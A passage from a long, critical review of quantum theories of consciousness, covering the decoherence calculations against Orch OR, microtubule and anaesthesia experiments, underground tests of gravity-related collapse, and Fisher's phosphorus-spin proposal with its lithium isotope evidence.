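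The reply also considers only one tubulin, whereas a 25-millisecond event needs about 2 × 10¹⁰ in a joint superposition. Each has its own nearby ions, any of which can destroy the interference. In Tegmark's calculation, the interference falls as exp(−t²/2τ²) for one tubulin and so as exp(−Mt²/2τ²) for M tubulins, which shortens the decoherence time by a factor of √M. For 2 × 10¹⁰ tubulins, the reply's 10⁻⁴ seconds becomes about 7 × 10⁻¹⁰ seconds. The version with beats needs 5 × 10¹⁶ tubulins, which reduces the time to less than 10⁻¹² seconds. Both versions therefore fail on the reply's own figures unless something shields the tubulins.

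Hagan and colleagues objected more generally that Tegmark's formula gives shorter times at lower temperatures, although cooling normally protects quantum states. *Quantum Models of Mind* finds that this argument applies the formula outside its valid temperature range. The factor √(mkT) appears because Tegmark assumed that the ion's position is as definite as the uncertainty principle allows. That assumption is cautious at body temperature but breaks down near absolute zero, where ions freeze in place. The objection shows that the formula has a limited temperature range, but a living brain is well inside it.

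### Ordered water, oily pockets and metabolic energy

To reach 25 milliseconds, Hagan and colleagues appeal to actin, a protein that can form a gel around microtubules. They suggest that the surfaces of the gel and the microtubules would hold the water between them in ordered layers and keep disturbances hundreds of nanometres away. They estimate that quantum states could then last 10 to 100 milliseconds. Afterwards the gel would turn liquid and let signals in and out.

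Actin gels form and dissolve quickly in neurons, and water near protein surfaces is partly ordered. But the proposal needs a region almost free of moving charges, and nobody has shown that one exists. Tubulin has a strong negative charge and attracts a layer of positive ions to within about a nanometre of it. Hagan and colleagues count this layer as protection because it weakens electric forces from farther away. Tegmark had already pointed out that these ions are also the closest source of decoherence.

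Tubulin's oily pockets shield electrons from collisions with water but not from electric forces, which are the only disturbance Tegmark included in his microtubule calculation.

Metabolism might also help. A laser works at room temperature because its energy supply keeps its light waves in step faster than disturbances put them out of step. Hagan and colleagues suggest that the fuel molecule GTP could do the same for microtubules, but they do not calculate whether it would supply energy fast enough. The comparison is also flawed because the light in a laser is not in a superposition of two very different states, and pumping in more energy would not preserve such a superposition. Preserving it would take something like the error correction in quantum computers, which spreads information over many parts so that errors can be found and reversed. Hagan and colleagues speculate that paths that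 wind around the microtubule could serve this purpose.

### Calculations since then

Mavromatos, Mershin and Nanopoulos (2025), in *On the Potential of Microtubules for Scalable Quantum Computation*, defend a model in which ordered water makes the inside of a microtubule act like a mirrored box that traps electromagnetic waves. They calculate that quantum states would last 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ seconds. That would be long enough for a signal to cross a micrometre of microtubule, which is all they require, but it is at least 25,000 times too short for a 25-millisecond event. They also report a 2019 calculation by Xiang, Tang and Xin that leaves out the ordered water. It treats tubulin as a dipole and accounts for how the medium weakens electric forces, as Hagan and colleagues had wanted, yet it gives only 1 to 100 femtoseconds (10⁻¹⁵ to 10⁻¹³ seconds).

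Some estimates of decoherence time depend on quantities that nobody has measured. *Quantum decoherence in Microtubules* (2023) gives a time of 1.6 × 10⁻²¹ C₀ seconds, where C₀ is unknown and depends on how strongly tubulin interacts with its surroundings.

Dewan (2026), in *Finite-Memory Extension of Tegmark's Decoherence Bound in Biological Media*, argues that Tegmark's times are too short because he assumed surroundings without memory, in which each disturbance is independent of the last. If disturbances stay correlated for a time τ_c, Dewan's formula amounts to

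τ = √(τ_T τ_c)

where τ_T is Tegmark's time. The formula cannot hold for very short memories, since it would then give a time of zero. The criticism also misses its target, because Tegmark's microtubule calculation does not assume independent disturbances. But even if we accept the formula and start from 10⁻¹³ seconds, disturbances would have to stay correlated for about 200 years to give 25 milliseconds. In water they stay correlated for about 10⁻¹³ seconds.

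Kopel (2026), in *The quantum lifetime of a future-referential feedback loop*, notes that estimates of how long quantum states last in microtubules span twelve powers of ten, and proposes measuring the lifetime in interactions instead of seconds. In the simplest model, a two-state system exchanges energy with a fresh particle in each round. If each interaction has a strength of 10⁻⁴, where 1 is a complete exchange, the system can carry entanglement for 17,627 rounds when the particles are in completely random states. At a tenth of that strength, it can do so for ten times as many rounds. Colder particles, even ones almost entirely in their lowest state, increase the number of rounds less than fivefold.

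Weak contact with the surroundings therefore matters more than low temperature. To last 25 milliseconds with a collision every 10⁻¹⁴ seconds, a system would have to survive 2.5 trillion collisions, each with a strength of no more than about 10⁻¹². Kopel does not say whether anything in the brain meets this condition.

### Does the brain need quantum computation?

The neuroscientist Christof Koch and the physicist Klaus Hepp argued in *Nature* in 2006 that the brain does not use quantum computation. Neurons communicate through electrical impulses and transmitter molecules. Both involve thousands of particles in constant contact with their surroundings, so the signals between neurons are classical. Networks of such neurons can explain much of perception and learning, and no one has found a mental task that requires a quantum computer.

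This puts the burden of proof on quantum theories, but it doesn't rule them out. In Orch OR, the signals are also classical, but entanglement spreads through gap junctions instead. Tegmark made the related argument that any well-isolated quantum system in the brain would decohere as soon as it communicated with neurons to produce a conscious experience. Defenders of Orch OR can answer that the experience is the collapse itself and that neurons receive the result only afterwards, but they still have to explain how the system stays isolated until then.

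### Photosynthesis and bird navigation

Plants and algae absorb light with pigment molecules and pass the energy to places where it drives chemical reactions. Mavromatos and colleagues cite experiments on marine algae at room temperature in which the energy seemed to oscillate between molecules for about 400 femtoseconds, as it would in a superposition. In 2017, however, Hong-Guang Duan and colleagues found that coherence between electronic states in a light-harvesting protein from bacteria lasted only about 60 femtoseconds. Researchers now attribute much of the longer oscillation in such experiments to molecular vibrations.

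These results show that living tissue does not destroy every superposition instantly. But 400 femtoseconds is about 60 billion times shorter than 25 milliseconds, and the energy moves only a few nanometres. If anything, the revised figure supports Tegmark's estimate for processes that move electric charge.

Birds may provide a better precedent. On the leading hypothesis, light hits a protein called cryptochrome in a bird's eye and produces two molecules with one unpaired electron each. The two electrons' spins start out entangled, and the Earth's magnetic field affects how their joint state changes. This alters the chemical products, which the bird could use to sense which way it is facing. Mavromatos and colleagues give a predicted coherence time of 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ seconds. In 2021 experimenters found that cryptochrome from European robins responds to magnetic fields in the laboratory, but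 nobody has shown that the birds navigate this way.

If the hypothesis is right, birds use a quantum state of spins that lasts millions of times longer than anything in photosynthesis. But the state involves just two electrons and hardly any movement of mass. Bird navigation therefore gives some support to theories based on spins, but it does not show that billions of proteins could stay in a superposition until gravity ends it.

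### Which theories does the objection affect?

The objection is strongest against theories that need large numbers of charged or moving particles to stay in a joint superposition, the main example being Orch OR. It doesn't count against Penrose's collapse law itself, which could be true even if nothing in the brain stays isolated long enough to collapse in the way it describes.

Stapp replied to Tegmark in a paper with the same title, *The importance of quantum decoherence in brain processes* (2000). He explained that he had designed his theory to work despite strong decoherence. Tegmark's calculation therefore does not refute it, though Georgiev's objection still applies. Chalmers and McQueen's theory needs no lasting interference either, because decoherence leaves both alternatives in the quantum state and consciousness can still reduce them to one. Beck and Eccles's theory needs only a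 brief tunnelling event at a synapse. Fisher's theory does need lasting entanglement, but between nuclear spins, which are much less exposed to the electric forces in Tegmark's calculation.

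## What have experiments on the microtubule theory found?

No experimenter has put tubulins into the kind of superposition that Orch OR requires and timed its collapse. The experiments people cite for or against the theory are less direct. Some measure electricity and light in microtubules, and others look at how drugs that act on microtubules change the effect of an anaesthetic. The most sensitive use detectors deep underground to test for gravity-related collapse in germanium and xenon, not in brain tissue.

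### Resonance

Bandyopadhyay's group has measured how single microtubules respond to electrical signals of different frequencies. According to the critical review *Quantum theories of consciousness* (Ma and Wang, 2026), the group's main claim since 2013 has been that microtubules resonate at particular frequencies from kilohertz to terahertz, in a pattern of three groups of three peaks that repeats at each scale. The group also reported that, in cultured neurons, megahertz and gigahertz oscillations in the microtubules matched the firing of the same neuron and its neighbours better than the cell membrane's voltage did. When the researchers transmitted waves at the microtubules' own frequencies, the voltage between two neighbouring neurons changed.

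Resonance alone is not evidence of quantum behaviour, since wine glasses and radio circuits resonate too. A long tube of charged proteins should have some electrical resonances even under classical physics. The work on neurons is more relevant to whether microtubules can influence when a cell fires. But a wave that reaches the microtubules also passes through the membrane, so the argument depends heavily on the choice of frequency. Ma and Wang think the findings matter, but they want other groups to establish that the resonances are reproducible and meet the quantum conditions of Orch OR.

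### Ultraviolet light in microtubules

Tryptophan, one of the amino acids in proteins, absorbs ultraviolet light and emits some of the energy as fluorescence. Each tubulin contains eight tryptophans. In *Electronic Energy Migration in Microtubules* (2023), Kalra, Benny and colleagues, including Hameroff and Penrose, measured how far the absorbed energy travels. They assembled microtubules from pig tubulin in a test tube and attached a dye to some of the proteins. When energy reaches the dye, the dye takes it up and the tryptophan stops glowing sooner. The team worked out the distance from how much the glow shortened as they added more dye.

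The energy travelled about 6.6 nanometres in microtubules and 4 nanometres in loose tubulin. A tubulin is about 7.4 nanometres across, so the distance in microtubules is roughly that from one tubulin to the next. A simulation based on the standard theory, in which the energy hops between amino acids, gave only 1.5 nanometres. Ma and Wang read the gap as a sign that the energy moves as a coherent quantum wave. But Kalra and colleagues still describe the energy as diffusing in steps. They suggest that the gap arises because the standard theory treats each amino acid as a tiny electric dipole, which becomes inaccurate when two of them nearly touch.

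Ma and Wang also estimate how long quantum states last in microtubules from how long such energy persists, about 10⁻⁸ seconds. But, as Tegmark warned, an excitation can keep its energy long after it has decohered.

The anaesthetics etomidate and isoflurane reduced the distance by about 15 and 12 per cent, to 5.6 and 5.8 nanometres. *The quantum-classical complexity of consciousness and orchestrated objective reduction* (2025) cites this result in support of Orch OR. However, Kalra and colleagues mention that picrotoxin, which causes convulsions, also reduced the transfer of energy to the dye. If a drug that overexcites the brain has the same effect as drugs that quieten it, the effect can't by itself explain unconsciousness. The team thought living things were unlikely to use this ability of microtubules at all. One photon of the light they used carries about 150 times the typical energy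 of molecular motion at body temperature. A few chemical reactions in cells release that much energy, but nobody has shown that they excite microtubules often enough to matter.

Babcock, Montes-Cabrera and colleagues (2024), in *Ultraviolet Superradiance from Mega-Networks of Tryptophan in Biological Architectures*, studied superradiance, the joint emission of light by many molecules. Suppose N molecules share one packet of energy, all in step. Each has the packet with amplitude 1/√N, so the amplitudes for emitting it add up to

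N × 1/√N = √N

The Born rule squares this, so the group emits light N times as fast as one molecule would. Babcock and colleagues calculated that superradiant states could extend over more than 100,000 tryptophans in structures built from microtubules. They then measured the quantum yield, the share of absorbed photons that a sample re-emits, and reported that it rose as the theory predicts.

The measurement and the calculation are easy to confuse. *Dimensional convergence at the nanoscale* (2026), which favours quantum accounts of microtubules, separates them: the experimenters measured yields of between 6.8 and 17.6 per cent, while the superradiant states come from the model. A higher yield fits superradiance but doesn't prove it. If an excited molecule emits light at a rate k and loses its energy in other ways at a rate j, the yield is

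k/(k + j)

An excited tryptophan can emit light, at rate k, or lose its energy in other ways, at rate j. The fraction that emit light, called the quantum yield, is k/(k + j). With k = 1 and j = 9, the yield is 10 per cent. Either doubling k or halving j raises it to 18 per cent. Assembling tubulins into a microtubule changes each tryptophan's surroundings, which could well reduce j.

Wiest and Puniani (2025), in *Conscious active inference II*, call the superradiance result decisive evidence that microtubules support collective quantum effects at room temperature. The yields alone are not decisive, but the effect is quite plausible, because superradiance in a dense, orderly array of molecules would not surprise a physicist and needs only very brief coherence.

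### Rats, mice and isoflurane

Orch OR's defenders expect drugs that stabilise microtubules to make an animal harder to anaesthetise. Khan, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Microtubule-Stabilizer Epothilone B Delays Anesthetic-Induced Unconsciousness in Rats*, working in the laboratory of Michael Wiest, a neuroscientist at Wellesley College. Eight male rats breathed 4 per cent isoflurane while experimenters timed how long each took to lose its righting reflex, meaning it failed to turn over within 30 seconds of being laid on its back. After three to six sessions, they injected each rat with epothilone B, a cancer drug that stabilises microtubules and reaches the brain. The sessions then continued for up to 22 days.

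The rats took 69 seconds longer on average after the drug (95 per cent confidence interval 37 to 109 seconds), and seven of the eight were slower. The effect size (Cohen's d) was 1.9, so the average delay was nearly twice the typical spread among the rats. The people timing the rats did not know which injection contained the drug.

The order of the sessions is a serious weakness. Every rat had its drug-free sessions first, so anything else that changed over those weeks, including any tolerance the rats developed to isoflurane, would look like an effect of the drug. Khan and colleagues estimated that tolerance could have added about 40 seconds, though the estimate was not statistically different from zero, and concluded that it could not explain a 69-second delay. But when they left out eight extreme values recorded after the drug, the confidence interval for the delay became 13 to 43 seconds.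 A 40-second effect of tolerance would account for a delay almost anywhere in that range.

Four other rats in the study never received the drug. They also slowed down by 69 seconds, over about 70 days. The experimenters then gave them a 41-day break and resumed sessions every two or three days, and their times rose by 4.5 seconds a day. The treated rats' times rose at the same rate after the injection. At that rate, a rat would average about 47 seconds slower over the sessions that followed, even without epothilone. To tell whether the drug caused the slowing, the experimenters would have to give half the rats the drug and the other half a dummy injection during the same weeks.

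Li, You and colleagues (2025) used that kind of design in *Microtubule-modulating drugs alter sensitivity to isoflurane in mice*. They gave mice one of four drugs or salt water for two to five weeks, with 11 or 12 mice in each group. They then raised the concentration of isoflurane by 0.1 percentage points every 15 minutes and recorded when each mouse lost its righting reflex. This measures sensitivity better than timing how long an animal takes to go under in a strong dose, because that time also depends on how fast it breathes the gas in.

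| Drug | Effect on microtubules | Isoflurane needed for half the mice | The same for salt water |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epothilone D | Stabilises them | 0.75% | 0.97% |
| Paclitaxel | Stabilises them | 1.05% | 0.98% |
| Vinblastine | Breaks them down | 0.74% | 0.98% |
| Morphine | Alters their proteins indirectly | 1.16% | 0.97% |

Epothilone D made the mice easier to anaesthetise, although a close relative of it had the opposite effect in the rat study. Vinblastine had almost the same effect as epothilone D, even though it acts on microtubules in the opposite way. Paclitaxel made the mice slightly resistant to anaesthesia, as defenders of Orch OR expect. Morphine made them the most resistant, but it acts on many other things in the brain.

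The mouse study confirms that drugs that bind to microtubules can change an animal's response to isoflurane. But it contradicts the more specific prediction that stabilising microtubules protects against anaesthesia, at least for epothilone D in mice. Ma and Wang nevertheless say that it broadly replicated the rat result, and Wiest and Puniani present it as a dramatic confirmation. The rat and mouse studies differ in species, drug and dose, so they don't refute each other. The mouse study is also flawed because Li and colleagues dissolved epothilone D and paclitaxel in other liquids before diluting them, but gave the control mice only salt water.

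Evidence from people is weaker. Khan and colleagues cite a study of breast cancer surgery in which some patients had received taxanes, the family of drugs that includes paclitaxel. These patients needed more opioid painkiller than the others and their blood pressure rose more when the surgeon cut, but their heart rate and the amount of anaesthetic they received did not differ significantly. Taxanes mostly stay out of the brain and often damage nerves elsewhere in the body, and that damage alone could increase the need for painkillers.

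### Wiest's case for a quantum explanation

*A quantum microtubule substrate of consciousness is experimentally supported* (Wiest, 2025, *Neuroscience of Consciousness*) argues that anaesthetic gases probably have one main target and that microtubules fit the role. More than a century ago, researchers found that the better an anaesthetic dissolves in olive oil, the less of it one needs. This Meyer–Overton correlation holds over a wide range of potencies for chemically very different substances. Doses of different anaesthetics also add up. Half a dose of isoflurane and half a dose of cyclopropane together make a full dose, although isoflurane acts fairly strongly on GABA receptors, which quieten neurons, and cyclopropane hardly affects them. In 2008 Edmond Eger and colleagues reviewed the known ion channels and could not find one, or a combination, that explained the pattern, but they had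 not ruled out microtubules.

Wiest adds that computer models of anaesthetics bound to tubulin reproduce the Meyer–Overton correlation, which he says no one can claim for any other target. But a good model of almost any oily pocket in a protein should give a similar correlation, because the forces that hold an anaesthetic there are much the same as those that dissolve it in oil. Ma and Wang note that nobody has yet shown the correlation in measurements on real microtubules.

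Anaesthetics also have other targets. Wiest accepts that GABA receptors contribute, because mice whose GABA receptors do not work are somewhat resistant to isoflurane. *Isoflurane activates the type 1 ryanodine receptor to induce anesthesia in mice* (2025) reports another target, a channel that releases calcium inside cells.

Even if microtubules are one of the main targets, the classical explanation of the colchicine results would apply here too. A drug that disturbs transport along microtubules may make synapses work less well and brain regions communicate less, and most neuroscientists explain unconsciousness under anaesthesia by this loss of communication. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that their result may be consistent with classical theories, but they regard it as a better test of the quantum theory because only that theory predicted in advance that microtubules would matter.

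Wiest replies that isoflurane does weaken synapses, but apparently by acting on a protein called syntaxin and on mitochondria, the cell's power plants, without involving microtubules. *Cellular and Microcircuit Mechanisms of Anesthetic Disruption of Conscious-State Organization* (2026) describes the effect on mitochondria. Isoflurane blocks part of their machinery, so synapses run short of fuel and can no longer recycle the packets that hold their transmitter. But mitochondria reach synapses by travelling along microtubules, so a drug that stabilises microtubules could change how many mitochondria a synapse has, and therefore how well it withstands isoflurane. Nobody has tested whether this happened in the rats, but Wiest's reply does not rule it out.

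His positive argument is that anaesthetics bind weakly to a great many proteins, and that only something as delicate as an entangled quantum state would suffer from such weak binding. That would explain why consciousness disappears first while other brain functions continue. Experiments on energy transfer do not yet support this step. The microtubules that Kalra and colleagues used were already full of paclitaxel, and the anaesthetics reduced the transfer anyway. So nothing suggests that a stabilising drug protects a quantum effect in microtubules from an anaesthetic, which is what the quantum reading of the rat experiment needs. (Wiest also cites brain scans and xenon isotopes as evidence for quantum states in the brain, but neither line of work shows that microtubules are involved.)

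Another objection is that microtubules are widespread. As *Quantum-Inspired and Non-Classical Approaches to Consciousness* (2026) recounts, the neuroscientists Bernard Baars and David Edelman pointed out that plants have them, and so do parts of the brain that don't contribute to conscious experience. Wiest sees this as a strength of the theory, because anaesthetic vapours also stop plants and single-celled organisms from moving. He thinks human consciousness is an elaboration of something that simpler cells already have. A sceptic will conclude instead that these vapours interfere with basic processes in all cells, and that this interference causes unconsciousness when it happens in a brain.

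### Radiation from collapsing matter

Physicists can test gravity-related collapse without any biology. In Diósi's version, collapse is a continuous random process that makes the position of matter more definite. By the uncertainty principle, making a particle's position more definite makes its momentum less definite, so each particle receives tiny random kicks. These kicks should make charged particles emit radiation, even in a lump of metal that nobody has put into a superposition.

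The amount depends on how finely gravity resolves the mass of a nucleus. If nuclei were points, the energy E_G in the collapse formula would be infinite and every superposition of positions would collapse at once. The theory therefore has to spread the mass of each particle over some width R₀. A smaller R₀ means faster collapse, stronger kicks and more radiation. For matter made of N_a atoms with N protons each, the number of photons per second at angular frequency ω is

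dΓ/dω = (2/3) G e² N² N_a / (π^(3/2) ε₀ c³ R₀³ ω)

Here e is the charge of a proton, ε₀ is the electric constant and c is the speed of light. The number of protons is squared because the protons in a nucleus move together and the waves they emit add up. A germanium nucleus, with 32 protons, therefore emits about a thousand times as much radiation as a single proton.

Donadi, Piscicchia and colleagues (2021), in *Underground test of gravity-related wave function collapse*, looked for this radiation in the Gran Sasso laboratory in Italy, where the rock above reduces cosmic rays by a factor of nearly a million. They ran a germanium detector inside layers of copper and lead for about 62 days. In the energy range they analysed, they counted 576 photons, and their simulation of ordinary radioactivity predicted 506. The theory predicts an additional

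1.8 × 10⁻²⁹/R₀³

photons, with R₀ in metres. Penrose's recipe sets R₀ to the actual spread of a nucleus, which for cold germanium is about 0.005 nanometres. The formula then gives roughly 140,000 photons. Donadi and colleagues found no convincing excess and concluded that R₀ must be larger than 0.054 nanometres.

Other detectors have since raised the limit. Curceanu, Bortolotti and colleagues (2026), in *Did the Gran Sasso Experiment Rule Out the Diósi-Penrose Theory?*, report the results on a common scale. The 2022 result from the Majorana Demonstrator, another germanium detector, was later corrected to 0.087 nanometres. XENONnT, a tank of liquid xenon built to search for dark matter, now gives 0.45 nanometres, which is 90 times the spread of a germanium nucleus.

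Maaneli Derakhshani and colleagues, including Diósi, concluded in 2022 that the Gran Sasso result makes Orch OR highly implausible if the theory relies on the simplest version of gravity-related collapse. The later limit makes the problem worse. Even with nuclei spread over only 0.005 nanometres, a 25-millisecond event would need more tubulins than a brain contains. With a width of 0.45 nanometres, neighbouring atoms overlap, and E_G falls by a factor of roughly 30,000 even if all the atoms in a tubulin shift together. The event would then need as many tubulins as about 80,000 brains contain.

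Penrose replies that his version predicts no radiation. He proposed a lifetime for superpositions, ħ/E_G, but never adopted Diósi's equation for how collapse unfolds, and the radiation follows from that equation. Gassab and colleagues accept this and still consider Penrose's model plausible. Curceanu and colleagues, who include Diósi and other members of the Gran Sasso team, agree as far as the logic goes. They write that the experiment excluded the combination of Diósi's equation with Penrose's value for R₀, but did not test Penrose's lifetime formula. Theories in which the random kicks are weaker at high frequencies may also survive, though their proponents would have to say how much weaker and compare the result with other experiments.

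The answer is correct, but without an equation for collapse, Penrose's proposal predicts no side effects that an experimenter could look for, and Orch OR has no account of what happens to a microtubule while it collapses. The remaining test is to look for collapse directly. Penrose and three colleagues proposed putting a tiny mirror into a superposition of two positions and watching whether the interference disappears at the predicted time. Nobody has yet isolated a mirror well enough from heat and other disturbances to do this.

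### From light to conscious collapse

Defenders of Orch OR often present quantum optical effects in microtubules, a role for microtubules in anaesthesia, and conscious collapse as one body of evidence. Each could be real without the others. Microtubules could be superradiant in a test tube without superradiance having any function in neurons. They could also be the main target of every anaesthetic gas but influence consciousness only by transporting materials inside cells.

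An experiment could connect the optical effects with anaesthesia. *Dimensional convergence at the nanoscale* proposes measuring whether anaesthetics, at the concentrations used in surgery, reduce the joint fluorescence of microtubules, and whether the fluorescence recovers once the anaesthetics are gone. Ma and Wang add that more potent anaesthetics should cause a greater reduction, and that researchers should record such signals in animals together with brain waves. They want several laboratories to register their plans in advance and publish negative results too. Any such test would have to include convulsants such as picrotoxin, because if they also reduce the signal, it is not tracking consciousness.

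Even a clearly successful experiment would be far from showing that gravity plays the role Orch OR gives it. The largest superradiant states that Babcock and colleagues calculated involve about 100,000 tryptophans, the number in 12,500 tubulins. By Hameroff and Penrose's figures, gravity would take about 11 hours to collapse a superposition of that size, but the light is gone within nanoseconds. The 11-hour estimate also assumes that the shared energy moves the nuclei as far as Orch OR supposes, which nobody has shown.

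The mirror experiment has the opposite limitation. If the interference disappeared at the time Penrose's formula predicts, physicists would have excellent evidence that gravity collapses quantum states. But the result would not show whether a collapse feels like anything, because a mirror cannot report an experience.

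## Which other quantum processes in the brain have been proposed?

Matthew Fisher became interested in the brain because of lithium, a drug for bipolar disorder that he has taken himself. In *Quantum Cognition*, Fisher (2015) assumed for the sake of argument that the brain processes quantum information, asked which of its parts could do so, and concluded that only the nuclei of phosphorus atoms would be suitable. He uses "quantum cognition" to mean that entangled nuclei change how readily neurons fire and signal. His proposal concerns information processing rather than experience, and it needs neither gravity-related collapse nor microtubules.

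### Why phosphorus?

Many atomic nuclei have spin, as electrons do. A nucleus with a spin greater than ½ is usually not electrically round, so uneven electric fields from nearby molecules disturb it. A nucleus with spin ½ responds only to magnetic fields, which disturb it much less. In a 2017 talk, *Are We Quantum Computers, or Merely Clever Robots?*, Fisher said that in water a sodium nucleus keeps its quantum state for about a tenth of a second and a lithium-7 nucleus for about 10 seconds. A lithium-6 nucleus keeps its state for five minutes because it is almost round.

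Among the common elements of biochemistry, only hydrogen and phosphorus have nuclei with spin ½. In living things, phosphorus mostly occurs as phosphate, surrounded by four oxygen atoms whose nuclei have no spin. Even so, a free phosphate ion loses its spin state in about a second because hydrogen nuclei keep attaching to it and detaching.

Calcium has no nuclear spin either and can take hydrogen's place. Fisher therefore proposed that phosphates store their spin states in Posner molecules, clusters of nine calcium ions and six phosphates about a nanometre across. The hydrogen nuclei in the surrounding water would turn a phosphorus spin about 10³ times a second, which suggests a lifetime of a millisecond. But the cluster tumbles about 10¹¹ times a second, so these disturbances almost cancel out, and the lifetime becomes

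t ≈ f_tumble/f_turn² = 10¹¹/(10³)² = 10⁵ s

or about a day.

### An enzyme that selects entangled pairs

Cells get energy by breaking down the fuel molecule ATP. One way of doing this releases pyrophosphate, which is two phosphates joined together, and an enzyme then splits the pair. The two phosphorus spins may be in the singlet state, which is entangled:

(|up, down⟩ − |down, up⟩)/√2

This state changes sign if the two nuclei trade places, while the three triplet states do not. Quantum theory requires the full state of two identical nuclei of this kind to change sign when they trade places, so the part that describes the ion's rotation must keep its sign for a singlet and change it for a triplet.

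In Fisher's model, the ion must rotate 90 degrees inside the enzyme before it can split. It can rotate clockwise or anticlockwise, and the two final positions differ only in which phosphorus is at which end. If the amplitudes for the two rotations are a and b, the total amplitude is a + b for a singlet and a − b for a triplet. When a and b are equal, the triplet's total is zero and it cannot rotate, so only singlets split. The two phosphates then drift apart with their spins entangled.

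A real enzyme may not be so symmetrical, and Fisher allows that a few triplets would get through. The problem may be worse than that, because according to *Quantum in Biology, Quantum for Biology, and Biology for Quantum* (Gassab, Adams and colleagues, 2026), more realistic models of the spins suggest that this reaction produces and maintains entanglement inefficiently.

### From clusters to neurons

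If two entangled phosphates end up in different Posner molecules, the molecules are entangled too. Fisher describes the six spins in each molecule by a "pseudospin" of −1, 0 or 1, which represents how their joint state changes when the molecule rotates by a third of a turn. By his calculation, two molecules can bind only if their pseudospins add up to zero. With random values, this happens in three of the nine possible combinations, or a third of the time.

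Suppose A is entangled with A′ and B with B′, and the pseudospins within each pair add up to zero. A and B are in one neuron, and A′ and B′ are in another. If A can bind to B, their pseudospins cancel. A′ and B′ have the opposite pseudospins, so these cancel too, and A′ can bind to B′. Both bindings are therefore possible a third of the time, compared with a ninth if the two bindings were independent.

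Once bound, two Posner molecules stop rotating and break up more easily, releasing 18 calcium ions. Calcium makes a neuron release its transmitter. The neurons that receive the transmitter would then tend to fire together, even if they were far apart.

However, this example does not need entanglement. If A and A′ carried opposite labels, like a pair of gloves in separate boxes, the chance would also be a third. Fisher suggests dividing a solution of Posner molecules between two containers and looking for simultaneous bursts of calcium. Even if the experimenters saw such bursts, they would have to rule out fixed labels to prove entanglement.

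Another weak point is how Posner molecules get into the neuron. Fisher thinks neurons swallow them when they retrieve the empty packets that held transmitter. The inside of a packet then turns acidic and dissolves the molecules, so the phosphates have to escape into the cell and form new ones within about a second, before they lose their entanglement. Each pair of molecules would also release only eighteen calcium ions when it broke up, whereas a nerve impulse normally lets in thousands, so many pairs would have to break up together.

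### A day, half an hour or less than a second

Fisher and two colleagues later raised the estimated lifetime to 21 days. In *Posner qubits* (2018), the chemists Player and Hore pointed out that Fisher had considered only disturbances from the surrounding water. The six phosphorus nuclei in a Posner molecule also disturb one another, which limits the entanglement between two molecules to 37 minutes. They expected the true figure to be far lower, because dissolved oxygen is magnetic, proteins and membranes could slow the molecules' tumbling, and a molecule might exchange an entangled phosphate for an ordinary one.

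The spins in each cluster also affect one another in a regular way, through the electrons between them, and this spreads the original entanglement over all twelve nuclei. Player and Hore calculated the probability of finding the original two spins in the singlet state, which starts at 1 and would be ¼ for two completely random spins. In these calculations, the two spins are entangled only while the probability is above ½. They found that it falls to ¼ within a second and only occasionally rises above ½ again, although entanglement among larger groups of spins might persist.

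Agarwal, Kattnig and colleagues (2022), in *The Biological Qubit*, repeated the calculation for 102 possible shapes of the cluster. In 95 per cent of them, the two spins permanently lost their entanglement in less than a second. In one shape, entanglement briefly returned after 119 seconds. The team also tried a smaller cluster of six calcium ions and four phosphates, where entanglement lasted for hundreds of seconds because there are fewer spins for it to spread among.

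| Source | Cluster | How long two spins stay entangled |
|---|---|---|
| Fisher, 2015 | Posner molecule | About a day |
| Fisher and colleagues, 2018 | Posner molecule | 21 days |
| Player and Hore | Posner molecule | At most 37 minutes, with long gaps |
| Agarwal and colleagues | Posner molecule | Usually less than a second |
| Agarwal and colleagues | Smaller cluster | Hundreds of seconds |

Even a second is enormously longer than Tegmark's estimates for neurons and microtubules, so Fisher was right that nuclear spins are a special case. But his scheme needs time for clusters to form, enter neurons, meet and bind. The smaller cluster might last long enough, though nobody has shown that it exists in the brain. Agarwal and colleagues note that nobody has clearly observed an isolated Posner molecule either.

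Pseudospin is also defined only if the cluster looks the same after a third of a turn, and earlier simulations by the same team found that Posner molecules are mostly lopsided and keep changing shape. Adams and Petruccione (2025), in *Spin quantum computing, spin quantum cognition*, conclude that the model lacks a convincing way for spins to influence chemistry. They suggest that nuclei might pass their information to electrons, whose spins are known to affect some reactions. They also mention recent work in which two phosphorus spins in ADP, the molecule left over when ATP releases energy, stayed coherent for milliseconds. That is long enough to matter for a nerve impulse, but far too short for Fisher's original scheme.

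### Lithium in rats

Fisher first became interested because of a 1986 experiment by Jeri Sechzer and colleagues. They gave female rats lithium-6, lithium-7, ordinary lithium or no lithium, from ten days before mating until the end of pregnancy. The rats given lithium-7 or ordinary lithium, which is about 92 per cent lithium-7, nursed little, built no nests and were not very alert. The rats given lithium-6 were very alert, and nursed and groomed their pups far more than usual. The two isotopes have the same number of electrons and so almost the same chemistry, but their nuclear spins differ.

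In his 2017 talk, Fisher admitted that he did not know whether the observers were blind to what each rat had received. It worried him that they had rated every behaviour of the untreated rats as "average".

In a 2020 study, researchers gave rats ketamine, which makes them hyperactive and serves as a model of mania. *Isotope-specific lithium bioactivity* (Delacour, Deline and colleagues, 2025) reports that lithium-6 reduced the hyperactivity more strongly and for longer than lithium-7 did, although the levels in the rats' blood were similar. Levels in the brain may have differed, since an older experiment found about one and a half times as much lithium-6 as lithium-7 in the cerebral cortex. More lithium-6 in the brain could explain its stronger effect, but would not easily explain the opposite effects reported in 1986. More recent measurements in mouse mitochondria and cultured neurons found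 no preference for either isotope.

Lithium's isotopes affect mitochondria differently, although they have the same effect on the two enzymes that researchers most often suspect of being lithium's targets. In *Lithium isotopes differentially modify mitochondrial amorphous calcium phosphate cluster size distribution*, Deline and colleagues (2023) found that lithium changed how much calcium isolated mouse mitochondria could store, and that lithium-7 changed it more than lithium-6 did. Mitochondria store calcium as calcium phosphate, so this result gives Fisher's idea some support. Nobody has yet shown that the difference affects signals between living neurons.

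In *Evidence for a possible quantum effect*, Straub, Patel and colleagues (2025), including Fisher, looked for the effect without living tissue. They mixed calcium, phosphate and one of the lithium isotopes at 37 °C and measured for five minutes how much light the growing particles scattered. They ran five trials with each isotope. When the solution started at pH 7.4, the isotopes gave the same result. At pH 8.1, the large particles were the same size with either isotope, but there seemed to be more of them with lithium-7. The effect appeared only within a narrow pH range.

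Fisher's theory can explain the direction of the difference. Lithium-7 should disturb nearby phosphorus spins more than lithium-6 does. If two clusters cannot bind because their pseudospins do not cancel, lithium-7 would scramble the pseudospins sooner and give the clusters another chance to bind. Straub and colleagues call this explanation speculative but say they can hardly think of another.

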